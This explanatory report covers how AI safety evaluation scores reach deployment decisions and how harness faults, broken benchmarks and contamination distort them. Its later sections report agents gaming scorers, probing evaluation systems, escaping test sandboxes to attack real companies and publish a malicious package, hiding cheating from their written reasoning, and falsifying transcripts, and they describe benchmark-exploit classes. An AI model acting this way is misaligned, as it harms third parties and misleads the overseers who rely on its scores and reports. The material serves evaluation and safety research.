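# Integrity and provenance of AI safety evaluation results

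## What is a safety evaluation result, and how does it reach a deployment decision?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into software or helping a novice grow a virus. Others measure protections, including how often the model refuses harmful requests and whether it stays within the limits people set for it. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and report them in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Governments and outside organisations also run their own tests, and some laws now require developers to assess these risks. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

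*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that the US standards agency NIST ran until March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A model's published score depends on many choices and several pieces of software, and an error in any of them can change the score.

### One test from start to finish

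In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release a model named GPT-6 Astra and wanted to know how well it could hack. One of the tests it used was *ExploitBench*, a public benchmark that Lee and Brumley (2026) built from 41 known security flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the problem, and has to build a working attack.

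The first step in an evaluation is choosing which version of the model to test. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as it changes during training. They also keep variants, notably "helpful-only" ones that lack trained refusals and so come closer to showing the underlying ability. Even after launch, different customers may get different behaviour from the same model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement published two days before the release, reports hacking scores for Astra as approved security users would get it, not as it behaves by default.

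The evaluation harness is the software that gives tasks to the model, runs its actions and passes the output to the scorer. Lee and Brumley's harness gives the model six tools, including one to run a command and one to submit an attempt, and stops after 300 turns. A turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call. They count turns because a spending limit would make models with expensive providers look less capable, and a time limit would do the same to models on slow servers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran the tasks on its own infrastructure, which it had updated since testing the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

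A scaffold is the set of tools, prompts and control code around a model that lets it act as an agent, working through many steps without a person. Harness and scaffold overlap in practice, but the scaffold is the part testers improve to bring out a model's full ability. This effort is called elicitation, and it can change an evaluation's result. Lee and Brumley ran models in a plain setup, with coaching during the run, and inside the makers' own command-line tools. On one flaw, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 hijacked the target program's control flow in the plain setup, but it ran code of its own choosing only inside OpenAI's tool.

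The scorer is the program, model or person that decides whether an output counts as a success. Here it is a program that checks for sixteen achievements, or "flags", ranging from reaching the faulty line of code to running arbitrary code. For the harder flags, the model has to demonstrate the ability. To test whether an attack can read memory that should be out of reach, the scorer puts a new random secret there each time and checks whether the attack returns it. The model may rebuild its own copy of V8, but the scorer runs the attack on clean copies. In other evaluations, the scorer may be a language model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes marking answers this way, using marking schemes from subject experts and calibration against human scores.

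OpenAI then combined the results of repeated attempts into one score. It let Astra try each flaw five times and pooled the flags raised across those attempts. A model that raised four flags in one attempt and two different flags in another would get 6 out of 16, or 37.5%, for that flaw, while a single attempt that ran arbitrary code would earn 100%. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws, and Astra's was 100%. Because running arbitrary code is itself one of the sixteen flags, this score means that Astra fully succeeded at least once on every flaw, but it could still have failed the other four attempts at each. OpenAI had changed the formula since the previous system card to match the public leaderboard, and the change raised scores slightly.

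Each run leaves a transcript that records the prompts, actions, outputs and, where available, reasoning. Reviewers can use it to see how a score came about. In one run, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but still achieved arbitrary code execution by recalling and exploiting a different, already published V8 flaw from 2024. OpenAI concluded that Astra's exposure to historical flaws, a problem known as contamination, may have inflated its 100% score. It then built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra could not have recalled those two flaws from training, so its ability was real even if the perfect score overstated it.

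OpenAI then had to compare the evidence with a threshold. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. No ExploitBench score corresponds to that definition, because the benchmark gives the model a known flaw and its fix, so OpenAI's experts also set Astra to attack a hardened browser. They supervised without offering ideas, and after 29 hours Astra had a working attack. The experts then noticed that their build lacked some of the real product's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In external tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6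 Sol solved 34, but Irregular recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI weighed all this evidence and judged that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI restricted work with Astra before the label was final. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, early results meant the company could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It confirmed the designation on 1 September, having already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, the leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with its advanced hacking abilities open at first only to a small group of testers. A high score on a dangerous-capability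 test therefore did not stop the release, but it made release harder and the decision more dependent on tests of whether the safeguards work.

### Integrity, provenance and validity

A result has integrity if the stated procedure produced it and nobody has altered it since. If a model scores 0.84 on a test where 0.80 counts as worrying, and an employee types 0.78 into the report, the reported result lacks integrity. A result can also lack integrity because of an honest mistake. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected scores it had published nineteen days earlier for Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. It had misconfigured the evaluation, so the scores had not come from the procedure it meant to run.

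Provenance is the record of which model, data, code, settings and people produced a result. This record can have gaps even if nobody has changed a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. A summary near the front attributes "all the evaluations in this section" to the final version of the model. But according to the detailed account a little later, the final version refused too much on tests of this kind, and several of the scores come from an earlier, helpful-only checkpoint. The passage with the two scores refers only to "Claude Mythos 5.1". Both scores may well be correct, but the text doesn't make clear which checkpoint produced them.

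A result's provenance also includes the version of the test code. When Anthropic recently updated its software for another virology test, the scores of two older models changed, with Claude Opus 5 falling from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rising from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful for risk. Still, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the new version, so it looks slightly stronger than Opus 5 when compared with Opus 5's new score but slightly weaker when compared with the old one.

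A test has validity if it measures what people take it to measure. OpenAI has retired a test in which models designed DNA sequences that certain proteins should bind to. Another AI model, BPNet, scored the designs by predicting binding. Even an untampered and fully documented score on this test would show only how far a design agrees with BPNet's predictions, including its mistakes, and not whether the proteins actually bind to the DNA. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, distinguishes two kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test captures the concept behind it, and external validity is whether its results carry over to real conditions. The guide also warns that automatic scoring leads testers to favour whatever a machine can easily score, and recommends checking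 such scorers against human judgement on a representative sample.

Much of the technical work on trustworthy results concerns integrity and provenance, and it often uses cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Lee and Brumley use one to specify the exact version of the operating system their tests run on, so that someone who rebuilds the tests years later can confirm that they are starting from the same version.

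### Which way an error points

Whether a wrong score is dangerous or merely expensive depends on the kind of test.

| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The model looks more dangerous than it is: needless delay or restriction | The model looks harmless: release without the safeguards it needs |
| Refusal test | The model looks safer than it is: unsafe release | The model looks less safe than it is: needless delay |

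A scorer that counts failures as successes can make a model look more dangerous on one test and safer on another. On ExploitBench, it would credit the model with attacks that do not work, and the developer might hold back the model for no reason. On a refusal test, it would count harmful answers as refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A result like that supports the case for release. Some faults make the model look safer on both kinds of test. If a harness loses the model's answer and passes on a blank, the blank fails the dangerous task on a capability test and contains nothing harmful on a refusal test.

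Refusals can distort capability scores, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge relevant to making biological weapons, and set the threshold for concern at 80%, the consensus score of human experts. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many questions fully. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%. The biosecurity group SecureBio, which also tested Astra, corrects for refusals by excluding the refused questions, which would give about 86% on OpenAI's figures. Either correction puts Astra above the threshold, so a reader who saw only the raw score would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

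Limited elicitation also tends to make capability scores too low. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound because better prompts, further training or longer runs could elicit more capability than its testers saw. Contamination raises scores, as does tuning a scaffold on tasks later used in the test. To avoid the latter, the AI Security Institute uses separate tasks for elicitation and measurement. These opposing errors do not reliably cancel, and near a threshold even a small error can change the result. Anthropic's score of 0.81 would have fallen short of "notable" had it been 0.02 lower, although the 0.87 on the second task was further above the threshold.

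### Who runs the tests, and what they stand to gain

Developers produce most of the results. Anthropic states that it ran the majority of its evaluations in-house. A developer benefits from high scores on refusal tests, but its interests conflict on tests of dangerous capabilities. A low score lets it avoid the pauses, security work and restricted access that OpenAI faced because of Astra's results. A high score advertises the product. Even in a safety document, its card, Anthropic says in the summary that the model has the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it has released. Developers are probably most tempted to understate a capability score when it is just above a threshold, because a slightly lower number would then save them the most trouble.

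Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test a model or examine the developer's evidence. Private ones such as SecureBio and Irregular depend on the developer for access to unreleased models, and a few have worked inside a company for a time. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its assessors payment or free use of its models, which some decline, and never makes payment contingent on the results. It also reviews what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy before approving it. These terms rule out a fee for a good result, but an evaluator that wants to see the next model still has a reason to maintain a good relationship with the company that grants access.

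Evaluators also face pressure to produce alarming results, because a striking finding brings attention and perhaps funding from people who worry about AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing concern about catastrophic risk from AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside testers, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes open questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. An evaluator can therefore face suspicion of being both too close to the companies and too eager to find danger.

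Government institutes have no model to sell. Britain's AI Security Institute counts the absence of conflicts of interest among the main benefits of independent testing, along with the state's ability to bring in national-security information. But government institutes' motives are not entirely neutral. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, presents its work as support for the confident adoption of AI. Reassuring results serve that aim, while alarming results help justify having such institutes. Limited time with the model is a more tangible constraint. The AI Security Institute tested how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but OpenAI reports that the institute could not complete the part of that work in which the model acts as an agent.

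## How do faults in test code and setup change a score?

Unintended faults in configuration files, time limits, network rules and automatic checks can change a score without any warning. The best-documented faults come from coding and hacking tests, in which a model works for hours on a computer that the harness has to keep running. Many of these faults make the model look weaker than it is, so a test of dangerous capability can understate the risk.

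### The wrong setting under the right name

Reasoning models often have a setting for how long they think before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a result for OpenAI's GPT-5 at "high" that came from GPT-5 at "medium". Aigazine reports that a bug in the group's code had mislabelled the setting. The result fed into an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI chose the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. After the correction, "high" did slightly better than "medium" on the tests, but both still scored about 150 on the index.

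The bug did little harm only because the two settings happened to perform almost alike. The mistake couldn't be spotted from the score, since 150 is believable for either setting. On a hacking test where longer thinking helps a lot, the same bug would cause the weaker setting's score to be reported as the stronger one's, even if the tasks and scorer had no faults.

### Crashes that count as failures

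Suppose a model would succeed on 40% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test if every run finished, and the developer has set the threshold for concern at 35%. A quarter of the runs crash because the connection drops or the test machine runs out of memory. The scorer finds no answer in those runs and records them as failures. If the crashes are random, the model succeeds on 40% of the remaining three quarters, so its reported score is 30% and it is wrongly judged safe.

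Dropping the crashed runs recovers the true score only if they would have succeeded as often as the others. Of 100 runs, 75 finished and 30 succeeded, so the score without the crashed runs is 30 out of 75, or 40%. In each row below, 25 of 100 runs crash, and the model would have succeeded in 40 of the 100 if none had crashed.

| Crashed runs that would have succeeded | Successes recorded | Score if crashes count as failures | Score if testers drop the crashes |
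|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 25 | 30 | 30% | 40% |
| 0 of 25 | 40 | 40% | 53% |
| 20 of 25 | 20 | 20% | 27% |

In the second row, the crashes fall on the hardest tasks, perhaps because those take longest and use the most memory. Dropping the crashed runs leaves an easier test and an inflated score. In the third row, runs crash when the model is doing well, for example because a promising attack needs a large program that the test machine can't build. Dropping those runs still leaves the model under the threshold.

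Let *c* be the share of runs that crash, *r* the success rate among runs that finish, and *q* the rate at which the crashed runs would have succeeded. The true rate is (1 − *c*)*r* + *cq*. Counting crashes as failures means guessing that *q* is zero, and dropping them means guessing that *q* equals *r*. A tester who knows only that 30 of 100 runs succeeded and 25 crashed can conclude that the true rate is between 30% and 55%, a range that contains the threshold. To narrow it, the tester has to fix the fault and rerun those tasks, which takes time with the model.

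In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, had about ten days of access to early versions of OpenAI's o1 models. Around 70% of the failures it observed looked spurious, meaning that a better setup might have removed them. Small changes to the scaffold raised performance substantially, but METR did not have time to fix the remaining problems. It said it could not put a confident upper limit on the models' abilities. A score with so many apparently fixable failures could not have shown that the models were below any threshold.

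The problem was smaller when METR tested GPT-5 in 2025. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and excluding the spurious failures raised it by about 18%, to 2 hours 41 minutes.

### Memory, time and chance

The machine a test runs on can affect the score even if the run doesn't crash. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic varied the computing resources available to an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that the agent carries out by typing commands. The gap in scores between the best- and worst-resourced setups reached 6 percentage points. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times if resources made no difference. The top models on leaderboards for such benchmarks are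 often only a few points apart.

ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the experiment, adds that Anthropic compared six resource configurations. Increasing resources to about three times what a task specifies mainly prevented spurious failures. Increasing them further let agents solve problems that they could not solve before. The first effect corrects a fault in the setup, but the second changes what the test measures. A tight memory limit is therefore suitable for testing how efficiently a model works, but not for testing what an attacker with a rented server could do.

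Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted Anthropic's approach. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with ample spare capacity and then chose limits that did not affect the final results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors come from models refusing or exceeding their output limit.

A fault that shifts a score by a few points is hard to spot because scores vary by a few points anyway. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on a coding benchmark, using three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model choose the most likely next word every time. Someone who sees a score drop by 4 points after a software update therefore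 can't tell from one run whether the update broke something. Differences between scaffolds make faults even harder to spot. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) found gaps of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model.

### Broken tasks and faulty scorers

Even on a stable machine, a model can fail because the task is impossible or the scorer is wrong. The clearest evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from public Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. The scorer then runs two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set check that everything else still works. The model has to pass every test in both sets.

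OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an older benchmark, and three experts reviewed each candidate problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review, covering the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required solution details that the problem description did not specify. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. Another 5.1% had other defects.

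One of the narrow tests imports a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description does not mention that name, so a model that fixes the problem but gives its function another name fails before the test can check the fix. An example of wide tests comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The tests cover all three bugs, but the description covers only one. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

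The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, which makes it about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that always wrote correct code but could not guess the hidden requirements would therefore score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, close to that limit, which may explain part of the apparent slowdown in AI progress.

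A model can score above that ceiling if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's later history. Faulty tests therefore favour a model that saw the answers in training over an equally able one that did not.

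OpenAI dropped the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks counted 249. Some of the faults inflate scores, because the tests check too little and an incomplete fix passes. The engineers classed this as the main problem for 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and the pipeline did so for 4.1%. The earlier audit would mostly have missed such faults, because it examined only problems that a model kept failing.

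The best models scored 80.3% on this set. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so some of their successes must have come from broken tasks, through lenient tests or lucky guesses. Lenient tests pass incomplete work even from a model that is trying to do the task, though a model may also look for such tests and exploit them. OpenAI tracks coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework and acknowledges that flawed benchmarks can distort the safety case for a release.

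Tasks can also break after release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, some caused by changes in outside software that the tasks rely on. Their repairs raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The defects therefore matter little for finding out which agent is best, but they matter more for comparing one agent with a fixed danger threshold, because a 12-point change could move the agent across it.

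### A sealed test with an open door

Capture-the-flag exercises are a common form of hacking test in which the tester hides a secret, called the flag, on a target machine and the model has to break in and find it. Anthropic used a set of these exercises from Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

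Neither company noticed for months. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and extracted data from it. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, searched for others and broke into an unrelated company.

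In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally disconnected its own target from the network by giving it an address that another machine was using. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times, then reached the internet and broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

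These faults can make a capability score inaccurate as well as cause damage. A scorer that checks only for the flag gives a model no credit for breaking into the wrong company. The Opus 4.6 run ended when the model used up its token budget, and the Mythos 5 run timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. A table of captured flags would not reflect the hacking ability that both models had demonstrated on real systems.

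### Anthropic's changing diagnosis

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been following instructions and arguably had good reason to think everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack after recognising a real company.

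By 31 August, Anthropic had partly changed its position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic went further, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

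The network fault was the same in September as in July, but by September Anthropic had tested the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation. It restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, altered the evidence they saw and checked whether their actions changed. If the explanation were right, signs that the internet was real should have held Mythos 5 back. Just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, such signs raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned that route in every rerun only when a line in the output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those reruns.

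Anthropic also had separate copies of Mythos 5 assess each piece of output from the run in isolation. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified about 1% as such. It was evidently able to interpret the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the middle of a task.

The reassuring part of the July account, that the research model stopped, also held up poorly. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. Anthropic points out that it might still have stopped later, but a single transcript had made a rare outcome look typical of the model.

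Other reruns suggest that the setup affected the models' behavior. The research model had lost its target because the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. When Anthropic gave the model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns of finding the target gone. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It acted against the target in about 69% of unmodified reruns, in 23% when a banner on the site prohibited access, and in none when a note from the operator prohibited it.

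Changing the setup can therefore prevent the behaviour without changing the model, and changing the model can largely prevent it in the same setup. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The incidents required both an open network and a model that would use it. Removing either one could have prevented the harm, so the blame cannot be divided between them into percentages.

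The label still affects what the tester does with a strange run. A setup fault means discarding the run, repairing the environment and starting again, while the model's own behaviour is a finding that belongs in the system card. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer to call it a setup fault. Anthropic's initial explanation was the more favourable one, although it published the correction itself within six weeks. It now asks outside testers who run its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, and to confirm that each task can be solved. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which a misconfiguration can make false.

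The simulated exercise has its own weakness as evidence about the newer models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where their output had described the environment as fake, which it was. Anthropic can't safely repeat the exercise on the real internet to find out what they would do there.

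## How can the model under test corrupt its own result?

A model that works as an agent can write files, run programs and sometimes reach the internet, and it may be able to use any of these abilities to influence its own score. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for reaching a goal. Researchers have long known that models find loopholes in the goal as written, and a model that learns to exploit them in training can do the same in a safety evaluation.

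The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tests models for the US government. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough of a hacking exercise. In grader gaming, it gets a passing score without doing what the task was meant to test. One CAISI task required the model to exploit a particular flaw to send a server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, and the scorer recorded a success because it checked only whether the server was down.

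NIST argues that only the evaluator's intent matters for validity. A model that misreads vague instructions and a model that knowingly breaks a rule produce the same wrong number. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a definition closer to the everyday meaning of cheating. A model cheats if it seeks a shortcut by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules, whether or not the shortcut works. Because definitions differ, cheating rates from different testers are hard to compare.

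### What the scorer trusts

A scorer has to use material from the place where the model worked, such as a finished program, a test report or a typed answer. The more of this material the model can alter, the more ways it has to corrupt its score. In CAISI's logs, several models edited the test files of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, so that failing tests would pass. These edits never worked, because the scorer restores those files before running them. But the scorer does not remove new files the model adds. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that one short added file can make the testing software report nearly every task as solved.

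Wang and colleagues reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying faults into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The model and the scorer share an environment, so the model's changes can affect the scoring |
| Answers shipped with the test | The model can reach the reference answers, on the machine or online |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs something that the model wrote |
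| Manipulation of an AI judge | The judging model takes part of the answer as instructions |
| Weak text matching | A long answer passes because the expected word or number appears somewhere in it |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task, or does not count its own errors as failures |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer accepts a result that the model could have written itself |
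| Excessive permissions | The model has powers that the task does not require |

Some of these flaws do little harm alone. Internet access may not matter until somebody publishes the answers, for example.

Wang and colleagues also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers, in seven groups. Many concern separation, such as whether the scoring code runs outside the agent's environment. For one question, designers run an agent that submits only empty answers, since any task on which it scores above zero has a faulty scorer. For another, reviewers consider what would happen if the agent controlled each input that the scorer reads.

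Working through 30 questions for every new benchmark and every revision takes a lot of time, so Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a coding agent that audits benchmarks automatically. BenchJack first maps how the scoring works and where the model's output enters it. It then searches for the eight classes of flaw, builds an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without solving any task, and runs it to see what score it gets. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official software and may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

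BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks of coding, web browsing, computer use and other agent work. It reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. The exploits scored close to 100% on all but AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one trick to work on all of them. In six of the ten, the main flaw was isolation failure, trust in untrusted output, or both. The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is, because most flaws affected either a single task or all of them, and one flaw that affects every task is enough to invalidate the whole score.

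Repairing the benchmarks was harder than breaking them. A second coding agent patched each one, and nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, it found new exploits, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle on those four (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro), and within three rounds the share fell from near 100% to under 10%, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after their patch. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the basic design of such benchmarks, arguing that extra code can't separate the model from the scorer when both run in the same environment.

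The audit shows what a model could do, but it doesn't measure how often models have done it. BenchJack had read the benchmarks' source code and was instructed to defeat them, while a model in an ordinary evaluation is given a task and may never notice the loophole. A hackable share of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits, and a stronger attacker might find some. Still, at least one published score did depend on such a flaw. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the project's history.

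### How often models cheat

CAISI searched its old transcripts with an AI tool and had people confirm each successful cheat. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark with the endless-loop task. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. On Cybench, all 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried at least once to guess the secret flag, and none guessed right.

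Newer models have cheated far more often. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They passed by cheating in the other 15.4% of runs, about fifty times CAISI's rate on Cybench. Part of the gap between the two cheating rates probably comes from the choice of models. CAISI's logs included many older models, and the only two it caught cheating successfully on Cybench, o3 and GPT-5, were among the most capable it had tested.

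Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The mildest prompt told them to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the answer online. The strictest listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more when told not to. The methods also shifted from web searching towards probing the test's own infrastructure. A clear rule therefore helps, but testers still have to read the transcripts.

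AISI used an AI monitor to look for attempted cheating in its hacking tests and found it in all five models tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and suspects that the details of a model's training matter more. In the most serious case, a faulty setup had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

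The security startup Gray Swan provides the widest comparison of current models in a public tracker of its safety tests, launched in December 2026. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Several of the rates below appear in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

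| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, because they measure conduct, and some of the acts Gray Swan counts would not fool a scorer. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using. But the differences between models are large enough to distort comparisons. If a capability test has a loophole, Grok 4.7 is much more likely than GPT-6.2 Astra to exploit it, and could score higher than a more honest model with the same ability.

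All of these rates count only the cheating that someone noticed. AISI tried asking the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, but they did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better as evidence. It often did not mention the cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the step in question. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. As far as AISI knows, none of those results came from cheating, but its reviewers may have missed some. They also have to assume that the transcripts accurately record what the model did.

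### Agents that falsified their transcripts

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scorer, and their attempts grew into an attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed that month. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigate for six days in all, on terms that allowed the company to redact confidential material. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages.

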